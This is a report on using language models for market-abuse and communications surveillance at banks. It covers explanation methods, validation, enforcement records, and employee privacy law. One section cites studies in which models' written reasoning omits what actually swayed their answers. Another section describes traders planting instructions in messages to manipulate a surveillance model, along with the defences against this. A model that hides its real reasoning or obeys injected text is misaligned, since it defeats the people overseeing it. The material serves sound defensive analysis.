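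Attribution divides a model's score among its inputs. A common method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. It adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the score. Suppose a model gives Tom's purchase these scores:

| Information the model receives | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither size nor timing | 0.05 |
| Size only | 0.20 |
| Timing only | 0.35 |
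| Both | 0.90 |

Size adds 0.15 if the model receives it first and 0.55 if it receives it second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.35. Timing adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.70 if it comes second, so its value is 0.50. The two values add up to 0.85, the full rise from 0.05 to 0.90.

The calculation is exact, but the result can mislead. Separately, size and timing add a total of only 0.45. The other 0.40 comes from the combination of an unusually large purchase with suspicious timing, and the method splits it equally between the two. An analyst who sees only the two final values would not learn that the combination mattered. Highlighted words have the same weakness, as in Behavox's example of a trader filling his own order before or after the client's. Attribution is more useful for finding faults in a model. If the account holder's surname contributed 0.30 to the score,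 the firm would know it had a problem.

A generative model can write a rationale for an alert, such as "Tom bought 50,000 shares three days before the bid, far more than his usual purchases, and deposited the money that morning." An analyst can check these facts against the records, but she cannot tell from the text whether they led the model to raise the alert.

The fourth kind is a record that lets someone reconstruct the decision later. It would contain the messages and trades as they stood at the time, the prompt, the model's version and settings, its output, and the analyst's decision and changes. For an agent, it would also list every search and its results. If the agent never looked up Tom's relatives, an investigator could see that in the log but not in the finished case file.

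The firm must store the output itself, because running the model again may give a different answer and the vendor may have withdrawn the old version. A complete record meets the binding rules' requirement for evidence of what the firm knew, who made the decision and why, although it does not explain the model's internal calculations. It also meets FINRA's suggestions on logs and versions. 1LoD reports that firms now have to show which data they considered, how complete it was and why they made each decision.

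### Whether a written rationale gives the real reason

Researchers call a rationale faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. A rationale can be convincing and factually correct without being faithful. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues steered two early models towards wrong answers, for example by giving them worked examples in which the correct option was always A. Accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points across 13 reasoning tasks. The models wrote plausible arguments for their wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern that had influenced them.

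In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether later models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering, disclose what influenced their answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

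Written reasoning seems more reliable when the model needs it to solve the problem. In another 2025 study, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made tasks hard enough that models had to work through them in writing, which made it much harder for the models to hide what they were doing. A surveillance model might judge the tone of a chat without needing written reasoning, so its rationale would deserve less trust. Its reasoning might be more informative when it has to match dates across five accounts.

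All these models are old, and none of the experiments involved market surveillance. A bank therefore has to test its own system, which it can do by adapting the method. Suppose the bank reruns 200 past alerts after changing only the trader's job title from "junior analyst" to "managing director", and the verdict changes in 30. If only six of those 30 rationales mention the job title, the other 24 leave out something that probably influenced the result. The bank should also rerun the alerts unchanged, because some verdicts will differ by chance.

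The bank can also test the model's stated reasons. If the model writes that it closed Tom's alert because he often buys on this scale, the bank can remove his earlier purchases from the record and run the model again. If the model still closes the alert but gives a new reason, the first reason was probably not decisive.

An unfaithful rationale, one that does not reflect how the model reached its output, can still help an analyst. If she checks the facts and agrees that they justify closing the alert, the rationale becomes her own reason for closing it. But if she accepts it without checking, the firm's legal record contains a reason that may have played no part in either the model's output or her decision. Logging which records she opened and which words she changed would help a supervisor tell these cases apart.

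### Validating a language model

In 1LoD's survey, 37% of firms said they struggle to validate language models. The true share may be higher, because each firm could name at most three difficulties in managing model risk. Four of the seven most common answers concerned AI, including a lack of in-house expertise and models that change faster than firms can approve them.

1LoD argues that validation is a more fundamental problem than explanation, because a language model's output may vary between runs. This makes validation harder but not impossible, since a bank can measure how often the output varies and in which cases.

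Validation starts with a labelled test set. Two experienced investigators should label each case independently, without seeing the model's answer, and a third should settle disagreements. The set should include innocent messages that resemble tips, such as a message about a surprise party. The bank has to keep the test set away from the staff who write the prompts. If they reword the prompt until it handles all the test cases, the score will mostly reflect their knowledge of the test.

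Testing how often the model flags innocent messages requires a large set of them. By the rule of three, even if the model raises no alerts, it takes about 30,000 innocent messages to show with 95% confidence that its false-positive rate is below 0.01%.

The bank should then run each case several times, because a single test run cannot distinguish between two models that both average 90% recall but miss cases in different ways. One model might always miss the same tenth of cases, while the other has a 90% chance of catching any given case on each run. Running the first model twice would catch no more cases. With the second model, keeping every alert from two runs would raise recall to 99%, although it could nearly double the false alerts.

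Testers can reword a message to check whether the model recognises the conduct or only familiar phrases. For example, Maya might write "deal with the food people before Thursday" instead of naming Northmere. Testers can also make a small change that should reverse the verdict, such as moving the message to the day after the announcement. The experiment on trading records showed that the prompt needs its own tests.

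Tests in other languages should use messages as people actually write them. One bank told 1LoD that its first system for Hindi "just didn't work" on Hindi typed with an English keyboard, and that this text needed separate models. Other firms had trouble with people who switch languages in mid-conversation, and with translations that lost the speaker's intent. A test set translated from standard English would not reveal these problems. An overall average can also hide poor results in one language. If 95% of true cases are in English, with 90% recall, and 5% are in Hindi, with 20% recall, overall recall is 86.5%.

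When a vendor updates its model, the bank should run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare the results case by case. Suppose the old version caught 180 of 200 planted tips and the new one catches 182. The new version may have caught 14 tips that the old one missed, but missed 12 that the old one caught. If those 12 are all from voice calls, the bank has lost much of its protection there. The bank can make this comparison only if the vendor announces updates and keeps the old version available for a while.

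Performance can also decline when the model stays the same, because traders adopt new slang, products and messaging platforms. This is called drift. Alert counts are a poor way to detect it. The invented bank's better single model raises about 118 alerts a day, 18 of them true. If its recall halved, the total would fall to about 109. Chance alone would move the daily total up or down by about 11, so the bank could easily overlook the change. Testing the model every week on a fixed set of planted cases would reveal the drop in recall much sooner, provided the bank keeps adding new kinds of case.

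Finally, the bank needs to sample dismissed items regularly. A small sample cannot prove that recall is high, for the reasons given in the arithmetic of missed cases, but it can expose a failure that affects a large share of messages, such as a filter that has started to delete genuine chats as newsletters. The purpose of surveillance is to catch rare events, and Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework says that monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance.

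### The dispute over human review

1LoD argues that human oversight only moves the bottleneck. In support, it notes that surveillance teams have to justify running an AI tool without such oversight, while fully autonomous weapons exist. The comparison is weak because many governments and experts object to such weapons over the lack of human control.

One head of trade surveillance told 1LoD that agents would move from supporting analysts to doing parts of the work themselves. Fear of regulators may hinder this less than 1LoD's argument implies. Only 7% of firms called regulatory pressure or unclear expectations a high challenge, and 67% said the risk of sanctions did not limit their move to more risk-based surveillance.

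The disagreement is partly about what "human review" means. Morrison Foerster explains the OCC's distinction between a human in the loop, who approves an output before anyone uses it, and a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene. The bottleneck argument applies much more to having a human in the loop.

Supporters of automation would need to show that an agent working alone misses no more true cases than the analysts it replaces. A bank could mix planted and past cases into its normal queue and randomly assign them to analysts, an agent, or analysts who see the agent's recommendation. If analysts wrongly closed 15% of true cases and the agent 10%, the bank would need about 680 true cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few banks have that many confirmed cases, so most would have to be invented. The bank would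 also have to include unfamiliar schemes, because an agent with a good record on known patterns might fail on them.

The FCA's position also needs evidence that reviewers correct the agent's mistakes when they work at normal speed and can see its recommendation. Suppose 100 true cases reach an agent, which escalates 90 and wrongly closes ten. A reviewer who checks everything correctly reopens three of the ten but mistakenly closes nine of the 90. The firm ends up with 84 cases, fewer than the 90 the agent would have escalated alone. If she reviewed only the closed alerts, the firm would end up with 93.

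These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters which of the agent's decisions a person reviews. In this example, reviewing only closed alerts catches the most insiders, but it sends every innocent person the agent escalates straight to an investigator. To protect those people, a firm has to review escalations as well and accept that it may miss some true cases.

Besides accuracy, accountability is another argument for human judgement. A report to the regulator can start an investigation into a named person, and someone at the firm has to be able to defend the suspicion. An agent could not be held accountable for a mistake, even if it beat the analysts in every trial. This is a good reason for a person to decide whether to report Tom, but a weaker reason for a person to read each of the thousands of alerts about newsletters and birthday parties.

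The FCA is better placed than any single bank to gather the missing evidence, because it can ask many firms for results in the same format. It could ask each firm how often reviewers overturned an agent's decision to close an alert, how often the reviewers were right to do so, and how many planted cases both the agent and the reviewers missed.

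## What enforcement records show about evasion

Concluded enforcement cases show how some people kept evidence away from surveillance. In the largest group of cases, better text analysis would not have found the evidence, because the firms had no record of the messages.

### Messages that firms never recorded

Off-channel communication is business talk on a device or app that the firm does not record. In December 2021, JPMorgan admitted that employees had conducted business by text and WhatsApp on their own phones, and the CFTC (2021) fined it $75 million. In September 2022, the CFTC (2022) ordered 11 institutions to pay over $710 million for similar failures. Supervisors and senior staff were among the offenders. In a later group of cases, the CFTC (2023) found that each firm had failed to keep "hundreds if not thousands" of business messages.

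The SEC (2026) counts 95 off-channel actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal year 2022, which began in October 2021. In an earlier release, the SEC put the number of firms at more than 100, probably because one action can cover several affiliated firms. The CFTC (2024) imposed over $1.23 billion on 28 institutions, which brings the total to about $3.5 billion. Some banks settled with both agencies, so adding the two firm counts would count those banks twice.

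Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Collects $390 Million in Latest Crack Down on Off-Channel Communications* quotes the SEC describing preserved records as "the primary means of monitoring compliance". As with JPMorgan's missing trades, a better model cannot make up for data it never receives. A language model could still look for traces in the recorded chats, such as a suggestion to continue elsewhere or an answer to a question that does not appear in the record. The firm could use these traces to decide whose phone to ask about, but not to learn what was in the hidden messages. Many of these alerts would be false, because colleagues also switch to private phones to make social plans.

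Recorded messages must also reach the surveillance system. The CFTC fined Toronto-Dominion Bank $4 million for failing to monitor certain communications of hundreds of staff over five years.

The off-channel cases are much weaker evidence of market abuse. In her *Statement of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero Regarding Holding Wall Street Accountable* (2022), the CFTC commissioner wrote that staff had used private apps to avoid creating records and evade oversight. The SEC now says that it identified no direct harm to investors in its own cases. Because the offence was failing to keep and supervise records, regulators did not have to establish why each employee had used a private app. Some may have been hiding misconduct, and others may have been answering a client who texted them.

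### How enforcement has changed since 2025

In January 2025 the SEC settled with nine investment advisers and three brokers over off-channel communications. White & Case correctly suspected, in *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions*, that these settlements might be the last of the sweep. Earlier settlements had required firms to hire an independent consultant and report staff discipline to the SEC. According to Cook and Ruppert's *SEC Off-Channel Communications Settlements*, they had also forced 77 brokers to reapply for FINRA membership under heightened supervision. The January settlements generally dropped these requirements, and FINRA then planned to ease its supervision of the brokers that had settled earlier.

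Several of the earlier firms asked the SEC for the same terms, and it refused by a vote of two to one in April 2025. One of them, Apex Clearing, went to court and lost. The Fifth Circuit held in *Apex Clearing Corporation v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) that better terms for later firms were not a reason to reopen a settlement.

The SEC's current leaders call the sweep a misallocation of resources and have shifted their attention to fraud, manipulation and insider trading. In fiscal year 2026 the agency obtained $343 million in civil penalties for all offences (SEC, 2026), compared with more than $600 million for record-keeping failures alone in fiscal year 2024. Hodgkins, in *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale*, describes a drastic decline in enforcement activity. Staff losses may also have contributed to the decline. Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building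 A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division* reports that the enforcement division lost hundreds of employees in two years.

The duty to keep messages remains, but it may shrink. Brokers must keep communications about their "business as such", a phrase the rule has used since 1961 without defining it, according to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported that the SEC planned two record-keeping proposals for October 2026, one of which would clarify or remove that phrase. The SEC had apparently issued neither by early December. The industry's main trade group wants to exclude messages that do nothing to protect investors, according to InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs* (2025). But a message like Maya's looks worthless to an investigator until someone connects it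 with a trade. Sullivan (2026) argues in *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not* that FINRA has not followed the SEC's change of focus.

### Code names in foreign-exchange chat rooms

In the foreign-exchange scandal, the banks had the chat-room messages in which small groups of traders from competing banks shared information about their clients' orders. The traders used code names to identify some clients. In November 2014 the FCA fined five banks £1.1 billion for failing to control such conduct between 2008 and 2013.

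Much of it concerned the 4 p.m. fix, a benchmark exchange rate then calculated from trades in a one-minute window. Suppose a bank has agreed to sell a client €200 million at the fix. If it buys the euros beforehand at an average of $1.3000 and the fix is $1.3010, it makes $200,000. A trader who knows that rivals also have euros to buy can time his purchases to coincide with theirs and help push the rate up.

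A language model might well have helped here. A code name defeats a lexicon of client names, but a model could infer from the rest of the conversation that two competitors were discussing an order, even if it could not tell whose. Behavox's own test offers some support. It used 690 suspicious sentences that a client had supplied, with typos, slang and other variations. The client's old lexicon caught 15% and Behavox's models caught 87%. But every sentence deserved an alert, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Slang is also easier to interpret than a private code, because a model can learn slang from other people's messages.

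Banks could also have found these chat rooms without reading the messages, because the participant lists showed traders from competing banks sharing a private room. Several banks banned such rooms after the scandal broke. A bank could also compare message times with its order records and investigate a trader who chatted with a competitor just before the fix and then bought heavily.

People who read the chats closely still disagreed about what the chats proved. In 2015, four banks pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to manipulate the dollar-euro exchange rate, but in 2018 a New York jury acquitted three traders who had belonged to one of the chat rooms. A model that flags such a conversation gives investigators a place to start, but they may still need years to establish what the traders agreed to do.

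### A tip by telephone

Rajat Gupta, a director of Goldman Sachs, left no incriminating text. On 23 September 2008, Goldman's board approved a $5 billion investment by Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway. About a minute after the board's conference call ended, Gupta phoned Raj Rajaratnam, who ran the hedge fund firm Galleon. Galleon funds bought Goldman shares in the last few minutes of trading, and Goldman announced the investment that evening.

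Investigators had no recording of Gupta's call. Prosecutors used phone records, the timing of the trades and a wiretapped conversation from the next day, in which Rajaratnam told a colleague that he had heard something good might happen to Goldman. A jury convicted Gupta in June 2012.

This tip was passed by phone, so no system that reads text could have found it. A system that matched phone logs with trades might have, but neither firm had all the information, because Goldman knew when the board had met and Galleon knew what it had bought. Text did help earlier in the wider investigation of Galleon, when SEC staff found an instant message to Rajaratnam that appeared to pass on inside information. A language model might have found that message sooner, which could have led investigators to Rajaratnam, but not directly to Gupta.

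### The people who are missing from the records

Enforcement records include only those who were caught, so they cannot be used to calculate the rate of evasion. The SEC's 95 actions could mean that 100 firms broke the rules and almost all were caught, or that 950 did and one in ten was caught. The number of cases also depends on policy and staffing, so the SEC could bring fewer off-channel cases in 2027 even if traders use private apps as much as ever.

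The records also misrepresent how common each method of evasion is. Suppose 600 insiders pass tips in recorded messages and regulators catch 20% of them, while 400 use unrecorded calls and regulators catch 2%. The records would contain 120 cases involving messages and eight involving calls. Someone who studied only those cases would conclude that about 6% of insiders use calls, when the true share is 40%.

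The same bias can enter a detector. Behavox built its early word lists partly from enforcement cases, which were a sensible place to start but reflect how people who got caught wrote. If a bank then tests its model on sentences from the same cases, the recall figure is weak evidence of how well the model would detect more careful insiders.

Sampling people before anyone suspects them would give a better estimate. The CFTC came closer to this when it examined the personal devices of some employees at U.S. Bank and Oppenheimer. All of them had broken their firm's policy, according to Global Relay's *CFTC fines two firms for firm-wide use of unapproved comms*. If the CFTC had chosen ten employees at random from one firm and all ten had broken the policy, we could be 95% confident that at least 74% of the firm's staff had broken it. But the CFTC was already investigating both firms and may not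 have chosen the employees at random. The figure would also measure use of private apps, not insider trading.

### When the person under review writes the model's input

Unlike a lexicon, a language model receives the firm's instructions and the message under review together as text, and it may fail to distinguish them. The person under review could exploit this by including text that the model treats as an instruction, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. The person could also write a false but plausible account of their trades, which the model might treat as true.

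No public enforcement case appears to involve either method being used against a surveillance model. This is weak evidence that such attacks have not happened, because after a successful attack the alert would be closed without leading to a case.

One defence is to treat messages strictly as data. The firm marks where the monitored text begins and ends, tells the model never to follow instructions inside it, and accepts only a fixed set of answers. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines et al., 2024) found that marking only the beginning and end of untrusted text roughly halved the success rate of attacks on GPT models. Inserting a marker throughout the text or encoding all of it cut the rate from over 50% to below 2%, but the study's attacks were not designed to get around these defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) adapted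 its attacks to each of 12 published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Both studies used models that are now old, but a bank should still ask whether its vendor's testers knew how the defence worked and tried to defeat it.

Limits on what the model can do are more dependable, because they hold even when an attack succeeds. A firm could let the model raise an alert based on a message but never cancel one raised by a trade detector. Analysts would then have to review more false alerts, since the model could no longer clear them from the trade queue. A compromise would be to let the model dismiss low-value alerts and have people check a random sample of those dismissed.

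A trader's explanation also needs checking against records. If he writes that a purchase was part of a regular pattern, ordinary software can retrieve his past trades before the model judges the purchase. The experiment by Luo and colleagues supports giving a model specific facts to check, although the instruction reliably helped only one of their four models.

Independent detectors limit the damage if the other defences fail. Suppose a text model catches 80% of tips and a trade detector catches 50%, and their errors are independent. Together they catch 90%. If insiders learn to write messages that cut the text model's recall to 20%, the two detectors still catch 60%. This works only if the trade detector never receives the text model's output. These figures are illustrative, not measured. Gupta's case shows that calls and trades can lead to a conviction without the text of the tip.

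An attempt to manipulate the model can itself be evidence. Traders seldom have a reason to write instructions to a compliance system when chatting with a client, so a separate detector could flag such messages for human review. The detector would need testing on innocent messages from staff who discuss AI tools at work.

### Deterrence and displacement

Better monitoring may deter people from breaking the rules, or it may teach them to do so on channels that nobody monitors. Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* argues that the penalties made firms take record-keeping more seriously, which is plausible but is an opinion rather than a measurement. A firm that archives more messages after a fine may have moved business back onto recorded channels, or it may have added new recorded channels while the private chats continued.

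The most direct measurement comes from *Exchange Trading Rules, Surveillance and Suspected Insider Trading* (Aitken, Cumming and Zhan, 2015), which compared 22 exchanges between 2003 and 2011. It counted suspected cases instead of convictions, which reduces the selection problem. Exchanges with more detailed rules and surveillance had fewer suspected cases but higher profits per case. This could mean that surveillance mostly deters small offenders, or that the remaining offenders wait for more valuable information. Total harm need not fall by much. If cases fell by 30% and the average profit rose by 40%, total profits would be only 2% lower.

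In *Legal Risk and Insider Trading*, Kacperczyk and Pagnotta (2024) found a similar pattern among individuals, using data from 530 SEC investigations. When expected penalties rose, insiders traded less aggressively, traded earlier and concentrated on more valuable tips. This is partly deterrence, since smaller trades usually mean smaller profits. But smaller and earlier trades are also harder for a threshold rule to catch. The study also has the selection problem, because it covers only people the SEC investigated.

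Evidence also suggests that insiders move to other companies' shares. In *Shadow Trading* (2021), Mehta, Reeb and Zhao found signs of more informed trading in the shares of a company's competitors and business partners before the company released important news. A bank that watches only its own clients' shares would miss such trades.

None of these studies tested language models, and nobody appears to have published measurements of how employees behave after a bank starts using one. A bank could introduce the model on randomly chosen desks first and compare them with the rest, but it would need an outcome measure that does not depend on what people write. The FCA has long published one such measure for the whole market, the proportion of takeover announcements preceded by an abnormal rise in the target's share price. Press leaks and good guesses also raise that figure, and a single bank advises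 on too few deals for a precise estimate, though several banks could pool their results. If suspicious messages became rarer on the desks with the model while unusual trading ahead of their deals continued, the most likely explanation would be that people had changed how they passed on tips.

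## The rights of the people who are watched

At the hypothetical bank, 999,980 of each day's million messages contain no market abuse. The rights of the people who wrote them depend largely on where they work. European law limits what an employer may do with staff messages, while American law mostly lets the employer decide, as long as staff know about the monitoring.

### When surveillance counts as monitoring workers

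The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour (Annex III, point 4(b)). A model that reads traders' chats seems to fit that description. But the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude AI that employers use "exclusively to meet external legal or regulatory obligations", provided they do not also use it to judge staff. Their example is logging transactions to comply with market-abuse rules.

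Searching every chat for signs of a tip goes well beyond logging transactions. A bank could argue that the exclusion still applies because the model's only purpose is to detect market abuse. This argument is stronger for orders and trades than for messages, which Article 16 of the Market Abuse Regulation does not mention. The guidelines would not bind a court even in final form.

The exclusion is much less likely to cover a system that rates individual traders. The draft counts "employee risk profiling" as monitoring behaviour, along with tracking how people interact with colleagues or engage with trade unions. One bank told 1LoD that it combines trading, messages, past incidents on the desk and HR data into a risk score for each person. It uses the scores to rank alerts and says they have revealed new cases of abuse. According to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk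 AI* (2026), a system that profiles people also cannot qualify for the Act's exemption for minor or preparatory tasks.

In 1LoD's survey, 93% of firms did not use trader behaviour to filter alerts, and many surveillance heads considered doing so unethical or a breach of privacy law. 1LoD dismisses these objections, partly because "no-one is suggesting" that firms would use behavioural profiles for HR purposes, but it also reports that profiling has revealed serious HR problems.

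Under the EU AI Act, an employer with a high-risk system must assign trained people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell affected workers and their representatives before using it. Workers can ask for an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them. These duties begin on 2 December 2027. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains that systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A bank that installs a system in 2026 could therefore avoid the duties for years, although replacing its language model might count as a significant change. The Act can also apply to a bank in London or New York if it uses the system's output in the EU.

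### Tone, stress and the ban on inferring emotions

Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI that infers people's emotions at work from biometric data, such as their voice, face or way of typing. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, the ban covers employers that use such a system as well as the companies that sell it, so a bank could not shift all the blame to its vendor.

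A tool that scores the stress in a trader's voice would probably break the EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work. The Act makes an exception for medical and safety purposes, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the Commission reads "safety" as protecting life and health, not preventing fraud. Monitoring staff for general stress or burnout does not count as a medical purpose. Deutsche Bank was testing tools for analysing tone in 2023, and these would now need careful legal review before the bank used them on staff in the EU.

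The ban does not cover emotions inferred from written text. A bank may therefore transcribe a call and have a model judge from the words whether the trader is frightened, but it may not have the model judge this from his voice. The bank may also use software to detect whispering, as long as it does not infer an emotion from the whisper. The distinction protects people from unreliable readings of their voices, but a model can also misread text, such as a sarcastic chat message.

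The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring "emotions or intentions", but the ban mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban also covers intentions, while Freshfields reads the Commission's guidelines as extending it to them. A vendor that claims to detect an intention to deceive from a trader's voice is therefore taking a legal risk, even if it never uses the word "emotion".

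Data-protection regulators had acted against such tools before the ban. In 2022, Hungary's regulator fined Budapest Bank and ordered it to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls. The regulator found that the bank had to weigh its employees' interests separately from its customers', because employees depend on their employer.

### Privacy law at work

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a bank needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. Consent is seldom a valid basis, because an employee can't freely refuse an employer. The bank can usually rely on its legal duty to detect market abuse or on its legitimate interests, but the monitoring must be necessary for that purpose. If the bank could meet its duty by monitoring traders and deal teams, it would need a separate reason to read the canteen staff's messages.

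The bank will normally have to carry out a data-protection impact assessment before it starts monitoring staff. The assessment describes the monitoring, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to staff and how the bank will reduce them. It should include the model's false-positive rate, because nobody can estimate how many innocent people's conversations analysts will read without it.

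The GDPR also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Automatically suspending an employee would have such an effect, but automatically closing an alert about him rarely would. Having a person make the final decision does not always avoid the restriction. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. By analogy, a bank could breach the restriction if its managers suspended everyone whom a model scored above 0.9. The UK relaxed its version of this rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Firms there may now make more decisions automatically, but they must tell the people affected and let them respond and ask for human review.

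The European Court of Human Rights set limits on employers reading employees' messages in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). An engineer had opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customer enquiries. The company banned personal use of its computers. It monitored his account for just over a week in 2007 and printed 45 pages of messages, including some to his brother and fiancée about his health and sex life, then dismissed him. The Grand Chamber ruled by 11 votes to six that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life.

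The Bărbulescu ruling lists what national courts should check, including whether the employer warned staff in advance, how much it read, whether it had a good reason, whether a less intrusive method would have worked, and what happened to the employee as a result. The court wrote that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". A bank has a better reason than Bărbulescu's employer did, because the law requires it to look for market abuse. But a bank that tells staff only that it "may monitor communications" has not clearly warned them that a model reads every message.

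In 2023, the UK Information Commissioner's Office published guidance telling employers who monitor workers to have a clear purpose, choose the least intrusive method and explain the monitoring in terms workers understand. Acas, the British workplace conciliation service, also advises employers to consult staff before monitoring them, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

German employees have a stronger collective right. An employer needs the agreement of the works council, which staff elect, before it introduces technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. If they can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The council has no say on points the law already settles. But market-abuse law does not prescribe which model a bank uses, who can open an alert or whether HR may see it, so the council can negotiate these points. It can also call in an AI expert at the employer's expense.

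### American law

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private employers. The federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 limits the interception of messages but allows it with consent and for some business monitoring. An American bank can usually get consent through its staff policies. New York requires employers to give new employees written notice of electronic monitoring, which the employees must acknowledge.

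Other laws limit what an employer can do with the results. Federal labour law protects many employees who discuss pay or working conditions together, and discrimination law can apply if a bank acts on alerts from a biased model. But no general federal law requires a bank to show that reading an employee's messages was necessary. FINRA's rules encourage brokers to review more messages, because a broker that reviews too few can face a penalty.

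### From market abuse to workplace culture

In 1LoD's 2026 survey, 89% of firms said they used communications surveillance to monitor workplace culture as well as market abuse, up from 59% in 2024. That would be 24 firms if 27 answered. The report's text says these firms "will use" the tools this way, but the survey question in its chart is about current use. The question excluded cultural problems that reviewers happen to find while looking for market abuse.

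Regulation is part of the explanation. In December 2025 the FCA published guidance on how bullying, harassment and violence can breach its conduct rules or make someone unfit for a financial job. The guidance took effect on 1 September 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes final guidance on non-financial misconduct in financial services* (2025). 1LoD argues that abusive behaviour can be an early sign of other wrongdoing and that firms should use surveillance to get ahead of the rules. It adds that surveillance teams compete with other departments for money, and that a system that detects more kinds of problem is easier to justify.

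A culture model could help people who are afraid to report a bully. It could also be more precise than a search for insider trading, because abusive messages are more common. Suppose 500 of the invented bank's million daily messages are abusive, and the culture model has the same recall (90%) and false-positive rate (0.01%) as the bank's better single model. It would raise 450 true alerts and about 100 false ones, for a precision of 82%, compared with 15% for insider trading. The actual precision would depend heavily on how the bank defined abuse, since two friends may insult each other as a joke.

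A legal duty to detect market abuse does not justify every other use of the same messages. Under the GDPR, a firm that collected data for one purpose generally needs a new justification to use it for an incompatible purpose. If the firm also uses its surveillance system to monitor company culture, the system could lose the AI Act's exclusion for systems that serve only a legal duty. The Act's duties for high-risk systems might then apply to the whole system, including the part that looks for insider trading.

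Under the FCA's guidance, firms generally have no duty to monitor employees' private lives, according to PwC, and Linklaters' *FCA finalises non-financial misconduct guidance* reports that they need not proactively monitor staff's social media accounts. Neither statement forbids a bank from searching work chats for harassment, but a bank that does so is mostly making its own choice.

Employees who complain may be at greatest risk, because a model that looks for resentment or disloyalty could flag someone who is organising a union or preparing to report fraud to a regulator. EU and American law protect both activities to some extent, but the employee could be harmed before anyone invokes that law. A bank that wants to monitor culture could use a model separate from the one that detects insider trading, with its own impact assessment and reviewers, and exclude messages to unions, lawyers and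 whistleblowing channels. Insider-trading reviewers could still report a threat of violence if they came across one.

### Who gets the false alerts

The invented bank's better model raises about 25,000 false alerts a year, or 1.25 per person if the bank has 20,000 employees. If these alerts were spread randomly across staff, 71% of innocent employees would be flagged at least once a year. With the bank's first model, each employee would be falsely flagged an average of 125 times a year.

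False alerts are likely to fall on some groups more than others. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black American speakers and 19% for white speakers. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues found that models were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues gave language models short texts in different dialects and asked them to judge the speakers. The models were more likely to recommend a criminal conviction for speakers of African American English.

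These studies used older systems, and none tested market surveillance. Current speech recognition is better, but the surveillance heads 1LoD interviewed still report worse transcription in some languages. One said their bank's tools had historically been weak in Mandarin, even though many of its staff spoke Chinese. Banks also have too few messages in some languages to automate review, so they use manual checks instead. People who write in those languages may therefore have more of their messages read by a person.

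Even a modest difference in false-positive rates can do considerable harm to a small group. Suppose 5% of the invented bank's staff write in a mixture of Hindi and English, and the model's false-positive rate is 0.05% for them and 0.01% for everyone else. They would account for about 21% of all false alerts, and each of them would be wrongly flagged more than six times a year. If the bank also used past alerts to calculate risk scores, each false alert would make another alert about the same person more likely.

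A bank can measure the difference in false-alert rates between languages without asking about anyone's ethnicity. If it ran the model on 100,000 innocent messages in each language, it would expect about ten false alerts at a rate of 0.01% and 50 at 0.05%. It should also compare recall, because a model that misses most tips in Hindi leaves English speakers under closer scrutiny than colleagues who write in Hindi.

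### One false alert from the employee's side

Ben works at a bank. On Tuesday he writes to a colleague, "Keep this between us until Friday, we're throwing Dana a surprise party." Dana is on a deal team, and a takeover announcement is due on Friday, so the bank's surveillance model flags the message as a possible insider tip.

An analyst, perhaps in another country, opens the alert. If the bank is in the EU or the UK, sending the data abroad needs legal safeguards. The analyst sees the conversation around the flagged message, in which Ben mentions a hospital appointment. The GDPR requires extra protection for health information, but this detail is now part of an insider-trading file. She recognises the joke about the cake and closes the alert.

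If she had not been sure, an investigator might have read a month of Ben's messages and checked his trades. Quality checkers, lawyers and the vendor's support staff might also have seen the file. His manager would not need to know unless the bank found evidence of misconduct.

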